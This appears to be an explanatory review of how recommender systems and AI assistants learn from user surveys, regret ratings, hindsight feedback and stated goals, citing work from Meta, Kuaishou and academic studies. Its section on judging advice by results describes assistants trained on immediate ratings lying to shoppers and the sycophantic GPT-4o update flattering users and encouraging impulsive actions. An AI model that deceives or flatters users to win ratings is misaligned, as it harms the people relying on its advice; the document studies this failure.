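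Two years after the "worth your time" question appeared, Gupta's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* announced tests of questions asking whether a post was inspiring and whether people wanted more or less of a topic such as cooking or politics. Gupta argued that surveys give a fuller picture than engagement, partly because people mostly answer them outside their immediate reaction to a post. This is a reason to expect more reflective answers, but it applies less to questions that appear inside a video player.

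These surveys seem to be good at finding content that people dislike. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. *USM* (2024) describes another team's survey model, which was built to limit negative experiences and corrects for bias in the answers. After it launched, user reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes fell by 2.57%, and the rate at which users called content inappropriate in surveys fell by 2.06%.

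A feed's ranking still combines the predicted answers with many predictions of behaviour. Meta says that Facebook's feed uses over 100 prediction models. Meta sorts the most frequently used ones into three groups by how well they indicate that a post will be valuable. The top group consists mostly of predictions about engagement, such as clicking, sharing and watching. The prediction that someone will find a post worth their time is in the second group. Meta also says that each prediction's importance varies with the person and the post.

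### Meta's interest survey

In January 2026 Meta described the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model, a newer system for short videos (Reels) on Facebook. Every day Meta selects some viewing sessions at random and asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for who saw the question and who replied, then reduces them to two classes, which loses detail but also removes some noise.

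UTIS, the model that learns from these answers, is small. Facebook's main ranking model already predicts how a user will respond to each video, and UTIS takes those predictions as inputs, along with some features of the user and the video. It outputs the probability that the user is satisfied with how well the video matches their interests. A few thousand answers a day would be too few to teach a large model about every video, but a small model can learn from them how the existing predictions relate to interest. It might learn, for instance, that a predicted share is a better sign of interest than a predicted long watch.

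The system therefore still relies on behavioural data, and the survey mainly changes how it interprets that data. UTIS gives two videos the same score if they have the same predicted behaviour and features, even if the user would rate them very differently.

Meta compared UTIS with an earlier rule for guessing people's interests. Users agreed with 63.2% of the matches UTIS identified, up from 48.3% with the earlier rule (precision). UTIS identified 66.1% of all the matching videos, up from 45.4% (recall). Overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

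These figures imply that users rated about 39% of the test videos as matches. A rule that called every video a mismatch would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's earlier rule. UTIS is clearly better than either, though more than a third of the videos it identifies as matches are mismatches according to users.

Meta uses the UTIS score in the final ranking, where a high score gives a video a modest boost and a low score moves it down. The score also influences an earlier stage, which selects the videos to be ranked. This matters for niche videos, because the final ranking cannot promote a video that was never selected.

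Meta tested the system on more than 10 million users in A/B tests, which give randomly chosen groups different versions of a product. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reported better retention in its announcement but gave no figure.

The change in ratings shows that UTIS does what its designers trained it to do. The change is weaker evidence that users were better off, because Meta used the same kind of question to train the system and to judge it. The fall in violations is more independent evidence, though it was much smaller.

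### Kuaishou's satisfaction survey

In the same month as Meta's announcement, Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, published a more detailed account of how to learn from very few answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, EASQ. A small panel at the bottom of the video shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" The user can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" without leaving the video.

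The panel appears on about 0.5% of views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of the panels. Kuaishou therefore gets fewer than 100 answers per million views.

A ranking model learns by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce its errors. If the same parameters predict both watch time and satisfaction, nearly all the adjustments will come from watch time, because there can be thousands of views between one survey answer and the next. Those adjustments can erase what the model learned from the first answer.

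EASQ prevents this by giving the answers some parameters of their own. The main model turns information about a user and a video, x, into an internal representation h. A small side module computes a correction, c = BAx, where A and B are matrices with far fewer parameters than the main model. (Engineers call this technique low-rank adaptation, or LoRA.) One network then predicts behaviour and another predicts satisfaction, from these inputs:

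Behaviour network: h + fixed(c)

Satisfaction network: fixed(h) + c

Both networks receive the same numbers. The word "fixed" marks the part that a network's errors cannot change. Training uses the behaviour network's errors to adjust only that network and the main model, and the satisfaction network's errors to adjust only that network and the side module. No amount of behavioural data can therefore overwrite what the side module has learned.

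Kuaishou ranks videos with the behaviour network alone. That network already receives the correction c, but a further training step pushes it towards the survey answers more directly. The step adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers use to train language models on human comparisons. It takes two videos, one of which got a better answer than the other. Let M be the margin by which the behaviour network favours the better one, measured as a difference in log scores, and let S be the satisfaction network's margin for the same pair. The training penalty is:

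Penalty = −log σ(0.1 × (M − S)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The penalty shrinks as M grows relative to S, so training pushes the behaviour network to favour the better video by more than the satisfaction network does. Ordinary DPO compares a model with a frozen earlier version of itself. Kuaishou uses the satisfaction network instead because it is still trained on new answers, whereas a frozen model would soon be out of date.

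This step does let the answers change the main model, so the engineers have to limit its weight. Ranking quality improved as they increased the weight, then fell when they increased it too far. They also removed each component in turn, and removing the side module hurt performance the most.

Li and colleagues then tested EASQ for seven days on 5.1% of the platform's main traffic, in two settings that they do not name. These were some of the changes compared with the existing system:

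| Measure | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Time in the app | +0.40% | +0.34% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

Li and colleagues interpret the increase in time spent as a sign of lasting value to users. A week is too short to show that, since even a month was too short in Facebook's test of removing quality terms. Time in the app would also increase if the videos had become harder to stop watching. The fall in dissatisfied answers is better evidence, but as with UTIS, it was measured with the same question used to train the system.

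*Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later Kuaishou paper, proposes a method that needs only behavioural data for training. The method gives more weight to pairs of videos on which the behavioural predictions conflict, such as when one video is likely to be watched for longer and the other is likely to get a "like". The paper reports that adding the method to EASQ improved it, and that rankings agreed better with questionnaire answers. Keeping the answers out of training allows them to provide a more independent test of the result.

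### Would people choose a different feed?

These company trials compare one engagement-heavy ranking with a slightly modified version. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked the more basic question of whether people want the posts that engagement ranking selects for them.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States through a site for paid online work. Each participant used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, while covering the page so they couldn't read the tweets yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the algorithm from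 the user's own choice of whom to follow.

Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt. If a tweet was political, they also rated its leaning, said whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and reported how it made them feel about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

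Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than tweets in the chronological feed. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random chronological tweet about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be about 45%.

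When Milli and colleagues asked people about the tweets themselves, people only slightly preferred those from Twitter's ranking algorithm to those from the chronological feed, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed's. Their behaviour suggests a much stronger preference for the algorithm's feed, because they used Twitter much less without it.

The content of the tweets suggests a reason. The algorithm's political tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.75 standard deviations. They were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents and made readers feel worse about those opponents. Readers may react strongly to such tweets without wanting more of them. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets' emotions and politics, and got similar results.

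The researchers then simulated a feed based on what participants said they wanted. For each participant, they scored the roughly 20 tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility than the algorithm's feed.

Most of the drop in hostility came from removing the other side's posts. The simulated feed had fewer tweets attacking the reader's own side, but about as many attacking the other side. Participants also felt no better about their opponents after reading the simulated feed than after reading the algorithm's choices. Someone who dislikes reading their opponents' posts would produce the same result by answering honestly.

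A small change to the simulation avoided some of this. Many tweets had equal scores, and the researchers had broken these ties at random. When they instead ranked the less hostile tweet first, the feed had much less hostility and didn't increase exposure to the reader's own side. A platform could therefore rank items by people's answers and use a social goal only to break ties, although this works only when there are enough ties.

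The simulation drew on only about 20 tweets, around half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. With a larger pool, people might have chosen civil posts by their opponents, which may have been rare in this one. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and rating 20 tweets in a row may have tired them. The audit measured what people say about tweets when they stop to judge each one, which isn't how they normally use Twitter.

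### When answers reduce favouritism

The Facebook audit of racial and religious bias described at the start seems to suggest the opposite. *Automating Automaticity*, by Agan, Davenport and colleagues, reports it alongside a laboratory experiment. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, a recommender in that experiment that learned from people's choices showed even more detectable bias than the choices themselves.

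In the audit, people's stated wish to see a post predicted how high Facebook ranked it but did not account for the bias. Milli and colleagues conclude from this work that ranking by stated preferences would reduce in-group favouritism on Facebook, although in their own simulation of Twitter it increased in-group favouritism.

They suggest that the two kinds of favouritism have different sources. Racial and religious favouritism may be largely automatic, so it fades when people stop to think. Political favouritism may be partly deliberate, so people repeat it when a researcher asks them what they want. On this view, ranking by people's answers removes the biases they would reject and keeps those they endorse.

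Another possible explanation is that people are equally biased in both cases but more willing to admit a political preference than a racial one. The absence of detectable bias in Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, supports the first explanation. This evidence comes from behaviour, so it doesn't depend on honest survey answers. But the two audits covered different platforms and kinds of relationships, and nobody in either was asked about both race and politics.

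Asking people what they want doesn't reliably make a feed less divisive. A platform that wants users to see more of their opponents' views has to make that a separate goal and justify it on other grounds.

### What a quick answer measures

Most deployed questions are about a momentary reaction. Li and colleagues explicitly base theirs on "experienced utility", a theory that treats people's reports of how an experience feels as a good guide to its value, and they contrast it with questionnaires about long-term interests or values. Tapping "satisfied" therefore states a preference, but not necessarily one the user would hold on reflection. Meta asks about interests, which last longer, but not about whether users are happy to have them. Someone might truthfully say that every video about a celebrity feud matches their interests and still wish they cared less about the feud.

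The timing of the question also affects which reactions a platform records. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video. This ensures they have seen enough to judge, but it leaves out people who disliked the video immediately and swiped away.

Li and colleagues compared the answers with behaviour to check that they were meaningful. People who tapped "dissatisfied" had engaged with the video less than they usually did, and people who tapped "satisfied" had engaged more. This is a sensible first test, since answers unrelated to behaviour might just be random taps. But the survey is meant to correct behavioural signals that the company considers noisy and biased, so the most useful answers are those that contradict the behaviour, such as "dissatisfied" from someone who watched to the end. This comparison cannot show whether those answers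 are right. Checking them would take other evidence, such as what the same people say the next day.

Even with accurate answers about single videos, a platform may not know when to stop. In the earlier example of the impulsive and reflective selves, the share of a session's items that the user would rather not be watching rises from about 17% to 64% as moreishness goes from 0.5 to 0.9. If the reflective self answered a randomly timed question about whether an item was worth the user's time, the share of "no" answers would rise in the same way, so the survey would detect a problem that session length doesn't reveal.

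A ranking model might still respond badly to these answers. The same video could get a "yes" at eleven o'clock and a "no" at midnight because the person has watched more by then. A model that ignores how much someone has already watched will average the two answers and attribute the result to the video. Even a model that accounts for it can only choose a different video, unless the platform also lets a low score end the session.

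Companies also choose questions partly by the answers they produce. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms tried different wordings to find a question that correlated with their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. A platform can then cite users' answers to justify removing low-rated posts from people's feeds, even though it picked the question for that purpose.

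Retention is an especially strong test because companies have a commercial reason to want it. Several platforms at the workshop reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, while other surveys did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this, but companies have since published some. Meta and Kuaishou both report that their systems improved retention, though Kuaishou's trial lasted only a week and Meta gives no figure.

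A study by Meta researchers shows where this test can lead. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, compared three questions in 18 countries, with between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each. One asked whether a video was worth the user's time and another asked how well it matched their interests. The third asked how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like it. The researchers then tested whether each answer helped a model predict if the user would come back the next day:

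| Information the model used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| With the "worth your time" answer | 78.0% |
| With the interest answer | 78.2% |
| With the intention to return | 83.0% |

Neither of the first two questions made a significant difference. This doesn't contradict Meta's claim that UTIS improved retention, because changing every recommendation may affect whether people return even if a single answer doesn't predict it. But it shows that what people call worth their time differs from what brings them back.

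Bakhshi and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer the third question. They trained a model to predict the probability of a positive answer, then boosted videos that scored above 0.76 and demoted those that scored below 0.38. In a 14-day trial, sessions per user rose by about 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large (0.026). "Not interested" responses fell by 2.6% and reports of bad content by 1.36%, which suggests that users saw less of what they disliked. The researchers acknowledge that the trial doesn't establish any long-term value to users.

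The question about returning predicts behaviour well, which is unsurprising because it asks people to forecast their own behaviour. The person who scrolls from eleven to midnight every night and regrets it every morning could truthfully answer "very likely". An answer that the videos were not worth their time would be more useful to anyone trying to help them, even if it did not help predict whether they would return the next night.

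## Time well spent, regret and hindsight

Someone who scrolls until midnight may find each clip mildly interesting, then close the app and wish they had gone to bed at eleven. Asking about a single clip would not reveal this, so some designers and researchers wait until the session is over and ask whether the time was well spent or whether the person regrets it. People who train AI assistants can wait longer and ask whether advice looks good once its results are known.

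### From a campaign to a company goal

In 2013 Tristan Harris, then a product manager at Google, circulated a slide deck urging his colleagues to respect users' attention. He later left the company and led a campaign called Time Well Spent, which argued that companies should care whether people are glad of the time they spend with a product, not just how much time they spend. The campaign and Moment, an app that tracks phone use, published ratings of which apps left people happy or unhappy.

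In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, adopted the phrase and said he wanted time on Facebook to be "time well spent". Later that year Google, Apple and Facebook all introduced dashboards that show people how long they use their phones or apps. The dashboards count minutes and leave users to judge whether the time was worth it, so the companies never learn the answer. Facebook did try to find out what people valued as part of its ranking.

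### Facebook's meaningful interactions

Since 2014 a panel of thousands of users had been giving Facebook feedback on the posts in their feeds. According to Bloomberg's *Facebook Is Counting on User Surveys for a `Meaningful' Feed* (2018), Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook would now ask the panel whether their social interactions on the site were meaningful, instead of about the quality of the content. Critics pointed out that relying on the crowd had made junk go viral. Zuckerberg defended the plan by saying that people "know what they want and what's good".

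To apply the idea to every post, Facebook translated "meaningful" into actions it could log and predict. According to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* described in September 2021, a "like" earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook adjusted the points for how the people involved were connected, and the feed favoured posts likely to earn many points. It is unclear how closely the points followed the survey answers. The company also wanted to reverse a fall in comments and other activity during 2017.

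Facebook's own researchers later reported side effects, finding that misinformation and toxic or violent posts were unusually common among reshares. Political parties in Europe told the company that the new ranking had pushed them towards attacking their opponents. One party's staff estimated that negative posts had risen from half of their output to 80%.

In a 2020 internal analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook looked at users' answers about whether posts were good or bad for the world. Posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, got more "bad" answers and fewer "good" ones than average. Platform staff at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had seen a similar pattern in shared content, strongest for posts that had passed through long chains of reshares.

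In 2020 Facebook stopped using predicted chains of reshares to boost political and health posts. The *Journal* reported that Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend this to other content if it would noticeably reduce the company's measure of meaningful interactions. Cunningham and colleagues note that Facebook went further in 2021 and stopped giving political posts any weight for predicted comments and shares.

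A Facebook spokesman replied to the *Journal* that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades before the site existed. A vice-president of engineering added that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team working to limit this. The spokesman was denying that Facebook had created the anger, but the researchers had said only that its ranking rewarded angry content. Still, he had a point about cause, since a rise in angry posts doesn't show how much politics itself had changed.

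An invented example shows how the points can go up while meaningful interactions go down. Suppose a friend's news draws two comments, 80% of which people would call meaningful, and a political quarrel draws ten comments, 10% of which are meaningful. Ranking by comments then moves the feed from the first row of this table to the second:

| Feed of 100 posts | Comments | Meaningful comments |
|---|---|---|
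| 90 from friends, 10 quarrels | 280 | 154 |
| 50 from friends, 50 quarrels | 600 | 130 |

Comments more than double, so anyone watching the points would see a success. But the share of comments that people call meaningful falls from 55% to 22%, a failure that a new survey would show.

The original survey was accurate. Comments were a fair sign of meaning in the feed as it was then, but ranking by comments changed the feed. The survey models in the previous section carry the same risk, because they too predict answers from behaviour. The company can partly protect against this by continuing to collect answers and retrain the models. A fixed number of points per comment stays wrong until somebody notices and changes it.

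### Which parts of an app people regret

Regret is a comparison between what someone did and what they could have done instead. Cho, Choi and colleagues, in *Reflect, not Regret* (2021), used regret to find out which parts of an app people would rather have skipped. For a week, 29 young Android users in South Korea, nearly all of them students, ran software that recorded which of 43 features they used in Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and the messaging app KakaoTalk. After some sessions, a timeline of the features they had used appeared, and they tapped any they regretted using. The prompt disappeared after five minutes, so it captured only immediate regret.

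Participants answered 4,069 of the 4,246 prompts and regretted at least part of 26.5% of the sessions. The rate was 41.9% for Instagram, 33.2% for Facebook, 22.0% for YouTube and 18.1% for KakaoTalk. In 648 of the 1,079 regretted sessions, they regretted using some features but not others. They generally regretted searching, messaging and posting less than looking through feeds and stories.

Interviews suggested several reasons for regret. People who checked their friends' posts again after a few minutes found nothing new and felt they had wasted their time. Others opened Instagram to search for something and got distracted, because the search box shares a page with suggested posts. Short videos made it easy to watch one more, and most of the features people regretted using near the end of long sessions showed recommended content. A designer could respond to the search problem by moving the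 search box, but would not learn of the problem from an overall rating of Instagram.

A low rate of regret can be misleading. Participants opened KakaoTalk about 52 times a day and Instagram about 17 times. If the rates held for every session, they would have regretted about nine KakaoTalk sessions and seven Instagram sessions a day. These estimates are rough because the researchers balanced the prompts across apps and session lengths. A company that targeted the rate could lower it by encouraging many brief, harmless visits without preventing any regretted ones.

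Guo, Fu and colleagues studied 17 adults in the United States for *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024). Their software asked participants why they were opening an app, then took a screenshot every five seconds. At eight each evening, participants reviewed the screenshots and rated how much they regretted each session. The language model GPT-4o sorted the social media screenshots by activity, and its labels matched those of human coders about 79% of the time.

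Participants most regretted sessions they had started with no specific goal, followed by those they had started to browse social media. Within social media apps, they most regretted viewing recommended posts and comments. When they opened an app to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else more than 60% of the time, and they regretted sessions slightly more when they strayed from their purpose.

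Both studies are small, but they used different methods in different countries, and both found that people often regret recommended content. The result for comments is also relevant to Facebook's points. Writing a comment to a friend may well be meaningful, but other people may regret reading the same comment thread.

### Staying longer than intended

Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) asked in *Before You Scroll Again* whether people regret long sessions or sessions that overrun. The 21 participants, most of them undergraduates, rated 1,445 sessions for regret and meaningfulness, and reported whether they had spent more time on each than they intended.

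Overrunning predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). When the researchers put both into one model, the coefficient for length halved to 0.18, while the one for overrunning barely changed. Participants also regretted sessions between midnight and ten in the morning more than sessions at other times, even after the researchers controlled for night sessions being longer. This fits the idea that regret depends on what the session displaced, which at night is usually sleep.

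The main result is weaker than it looks, because participants reported their intentions only after the session, when they also reported their regret. Someone who feels bad about an hour of scrolling may decide that they never meant to stay so long. Asking people how long they plan to stay when they open the app would avoid this problem, much as Guo and colleagues asked for a purpose at the start.

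Ratings of regret and meaning were only weakly correlated (−0.18), so either one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Someone may find watching five minutes of silly videos at a bus stop meaningless and still not regret it. A platform that asks whether interactions are meaningful, as Facebook did, will therefore learn little about what people regret.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried to predict regret before a session began. Given one session that a participant regretted more than usual and one that they didn't, a model using only phone records identified the more regretted session about 73% of the time on average. Adding data from a smartwatch raised this to just 74%. The predictions met the researchers' standard for individual use in only 5 of 19 participants.

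### When to ask

Cho and colleagues asked about regret immediately, while Guo and colleagues waited until evening because people may need time to compare what they did with the alternatives. The delay could change the answer. Cho and colleagues point out that a student might enjoy some videos and feel no regret when they end, but regret them a few hours later because an assignment is unfinished. Neither team asked about the same session at both times, so the size of this effect is unknown.

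A platform that asked people only about that evening's session would miss regrets that develop over years. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research by the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec, who found that in the short term people mostly regret things they did, and in the long term things they failed to do. Someone might not regret any particular evening of scrolling, but regret five years later that they never learned to play the piano.

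### How memory rates a session

Asking later also means relying on memory. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished experienced utility, which adds up how good or bad each moment feels, from remembered utility, which is how good or bad the whole episode seems afterwards. He and his colleagues found that people's later ratings often come close to the average of how they felt at the most intense moment and at the end, a pattern called the peak-end rule. The rule leaves out how long the episode lasted, an omission psychologists call duration neglect.

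In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and colleagues had students hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly warmer, though still unpleasant. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69% chose the longer one, which contained more pain but ended better.

The same thing could happen with an evening's viewing. Suppose Dana, the viewer of celebrity gossip, watches for 40 minutes on two evenings and rates her enjoyment from 0 to 10 every ten minutes. On Monday she enjoys a cooking series until a dull final episode. On Tuesday she flicks through dull clips, but the last one is wonderful.

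| Evening | Ratings | Total | Later rating by the peak-end rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 7, 7, 7, 3 | 24 | (7 + 3) / 2 = 5 |
| Tuesday | 3, 3, 3, 8 | 17 | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 |

Monday was better for most of the evening, but Dana would remember Tuesday as better. If she had spent another hour on dull clips before finding the good one, her later rating of Tuesday would still be 8. A site could get high ratings the next day by saving its best clip for last.

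Real memories are less extreme than this. A 2022 meta-analysis led by Balca Alaybek found that the peak-end average predicted later ratings well, but that the ordinary average of all the moments did about as well. The length of the episode had almost no effect, which is the more serious problem for anyone studying overuse. In the earlier model of an impulsive and a reflective self, each unwanted item takes up the same amount of the user's time, so 20 unwanted items do ten times as much harm as two, but the user's memories of the two cases may barely differ.

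Duration neglect also makes it harder to interpret the finding that session length has little to do with regret. Long sessions may do little harm if people intend them. Or people may neglect duration when they look back, in which case length could have little effect on the regret they report even if every extra minute left them worse off.

### Trusting the moment or the memory

The argument for trusting moment-by-moment ratings is that people live through every minute, including the ones they forget. The students who chose the longer cold-water trial chose more pain, probably because their memories had misled them. Researchers who asked them only afterwards would count this choice as a success.

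A rating given in the moment can leave out most of what matters. A mountaineer may be cold and frightened for much of a climb and still be right to value it. Someone rating their scrolling at eleven at night does not yet know how tired they will be at work the next day. Interrupting someone to ask for a rating can also spoil the experience being rated.

As time passes, people learn new facts, such as how tired they are, and forget old ones, such as how long they watched. Separating these two effects can settle part of this disagreement. A designer can reduce the forgetting without losing the new facts by showing people a record of the session before asking. Cho and colleagues' timeline and Guo and colleagues' screenshots both do this.

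But the record can influence the answer. One participant told Cho and colleagues that an app's total time was easy to excuse because it included messages, but that a record of ten minutes on the news feed would not be. Cho and colleagues accept that such a summary can cause regret in the short run. Whether that regret is a distortion or an accurate reaction depends on what the person would think after considering the whole evening, including the parts they enjoyed.

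### Judging advice by its results

AI assistants raise a similar problem. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The raters usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it, so they have to guess how it will turn out, and the assistant's words influence the guess.

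Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution when none of the three for sale has it. They score buying an unsuitable product as −1, buying nothing as 0, and buying a suitable product as up to 1, depending on how its price compares with that of the cheapest suitable one.

Suppose the assistant falsely says that one of the televisions is 8K and the best value, and the shopper is 90% sure this is true. The shopper expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 from buying it. If the assistant tells the truth, the shopper buys nothing and gets a utility of 0. The shopper therefore rates the conversation higher at its end if the assistant lies, even though buying the television gives them a utility of −1.

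In general, the two ways of rating average the same utility over different predictions:

Foresight value = average utility over the outcomes that the person expects after the conversation

Hindsight value = average utility over the outcomes that a separate model of the world predicts

An assistant can raise the foresight value by making the person too optimistic. It cannot raise the hindsight value this way if the designers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The method that Liang and colleagues propose, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), works as follows:

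1. A simulated shopper talks to the assistant and decides what to buy.
2. A world model simulates the result, such as whether the television turns out to be 8K.
3. A judge who has seen the result compares two such interactions and picks the better one.
4. Training makes the assistant more likely to respond as it did in the preferred interaction.

In the main experiments, a large language model served as both the judge and the world model. When it judged immediately after the conversation, training raised its satisfaction ratings but pushed the shopper's true utility below zero. When it saw the simulated result before judging, both rose.

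Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants on 200 people, who shopped in ten scenarios with assigned requirements. The participants rated the assistant, found out whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, which gave a measure of regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
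|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the results, even though one of them left the average shopper worse off than if they had bought nothing. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can fail to detect bad advice. The comparison also avoids most of the problems with memory, because people changed their ratings when they learned a new fact.

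Hindsight works unusually well in the shopping task because it is easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution. Someone who asks whether to leave their job may not know for years whether the advice was good, and will never find out how the other choice would have gone. A simulation can provide an answer sooner, but if its world model has errors, the assistant would learn to give advice that works only in the simulation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage situations will need simulations that adapt to the context.

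### The flattering update to GPT-4o

An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, showed the limits of immediate feedback in April 2025. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please people sycophancy.

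According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward signal. The company noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. It believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept the flattery under control. OpenAI had already admitted in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, that it had focused "too much on short-term feedback".

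The ratings also failed as a test before the release. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, and measures that included thumbs-up ratings suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users.

OpenAI blamed several changes in combination and called its explanation an early assessment, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings. But the failure resembles the one in the shopping experiment, where people were satisfied with an assistant until they discovered the consequences.

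OpenAI's remedies relied more on expert judgement than on asking users later. The company promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over concerns about the model's behaviour even when user trials looked good. Hindsight ratings might have helped with advice that soon went wrong. They would have been less useful when the model had encouraged someone to cut off a friend, because that person might believe for years that the model had been right.

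## Stated goals and aspirations

A goal is about what should happen next, while a rating, even one given with hindsight, is about something that has already happened. Dana, the viewer of celebrity gossip, can tell a video site that she wants to cut down on gossip and learn to cook, even if nothing in her log suggests an interest in food. The main reason to ask people for goals is to learn about wants like this that their behaviour doesn't show. But their answers are hard to check, because there may be no past behaviour to compare them with.

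To act on Dana's goal, the site has to get her to express it, turn her words into a rule that applies to any video, score videos by that rule, and let her correct the rule when the results disappoint her. Recent systems differ most in how they get people to express their goals.

### From a sentence to a ranking

A feed that ranks items by predicted engagement has no input for a user's goals. *Shape Your Feed* (2026), which proposes a conversational system for commercial feeds, points out that even a "not interested" button only adds one more event to the record of the user's behaviour. If someone taps it on a gossip clip, the tap doesn't show whether they object to the topic, the presenter or the tone.

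*CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes a way to add written requests to a recommender system. A language model predicts how someone who made a given request would judge an item. The platform weights this prediction and adds it to the clicks, likes and other signals it already uses. The request also affects which items the system retrieves for ranking, so it can bring up videos that would otherwise not have been considered.

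In the earlier example, Dana had a 70% chance of finishing a gossip clip and a 50% chance of finishing a cooking lesson. Suppose she writes "less gossip, more weeknight cooking", and the language model estimates a 10% chance that she would approve of the clip and a 90% chance that she would approve of the lesson. With a weight of w on the request, the clip scores 0.70 + 0.10w and the lesson scores 0.50 + 0.90w, so the lesson ranks first once w is above 0.25. When the site used predicted survey answers, w had to be above two-thirds because the predictions for the two videos were much closer together.

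The platform still chooses w, so it can accept Dana's instruction and go on showing her the gossip first.

### A menu of values

People can also choose from a list instead of writing. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) bases its list on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which distinguishes 19 values, such as caring, achievement, tradition and pleasure, and treats some as in tension with others. The user sets a slider to give each value a weight from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). GPT-4o scores every post from 0 to 6 on each value. The post's ranking score is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the user's weight for that value.

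Suppose Dana gives caring a weight of 1 and pleasure a weight of −0.5. A post about volunteers cooking for their neighbours that scores 5 for caring and 2 for pleasure gets a total of 5 − 1 = 4. A gossip post that scores 0 for caring and 6 for pleasure gets −3. Anyone can see why the first post ranks higher, but a simple sum can't express conditions, such as wanting caring only in posts about politics.

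In the first experiment, 141 people in the United States rated their values on a 57-item questionnaire instead of using sliders. The researchers then reordered posts from each person's Twitter (now X) feed by one of the values that person had rated most highly. Participants saw the new feed beside Twitter's own and had to pick the one with more of that value. They were right 76.1% of the time. In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves and then tried to recognise the feed they had designed. They succeeded 63.4% of the time overall, and 72.6% if they had moved only one slider.

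Someone who guesses will be right half the time, so a success rate of 63.4% is what we would see if people truly recognised their feed in about 27% of trials and guessed in the rest. If people can't recognise their own choices in a feed, they can hardly be said to control it. But recognising them doesn't mean that they like the feed or benefit from it, and the experiments weren't designed to test that.

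Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found that the order of posts in people's chosen feeds barely correlated with Twitter's order (0.06). They conclude that current rankings do not reflect the values users want to see. The correlation alone is weak support for this, since shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation near zero.

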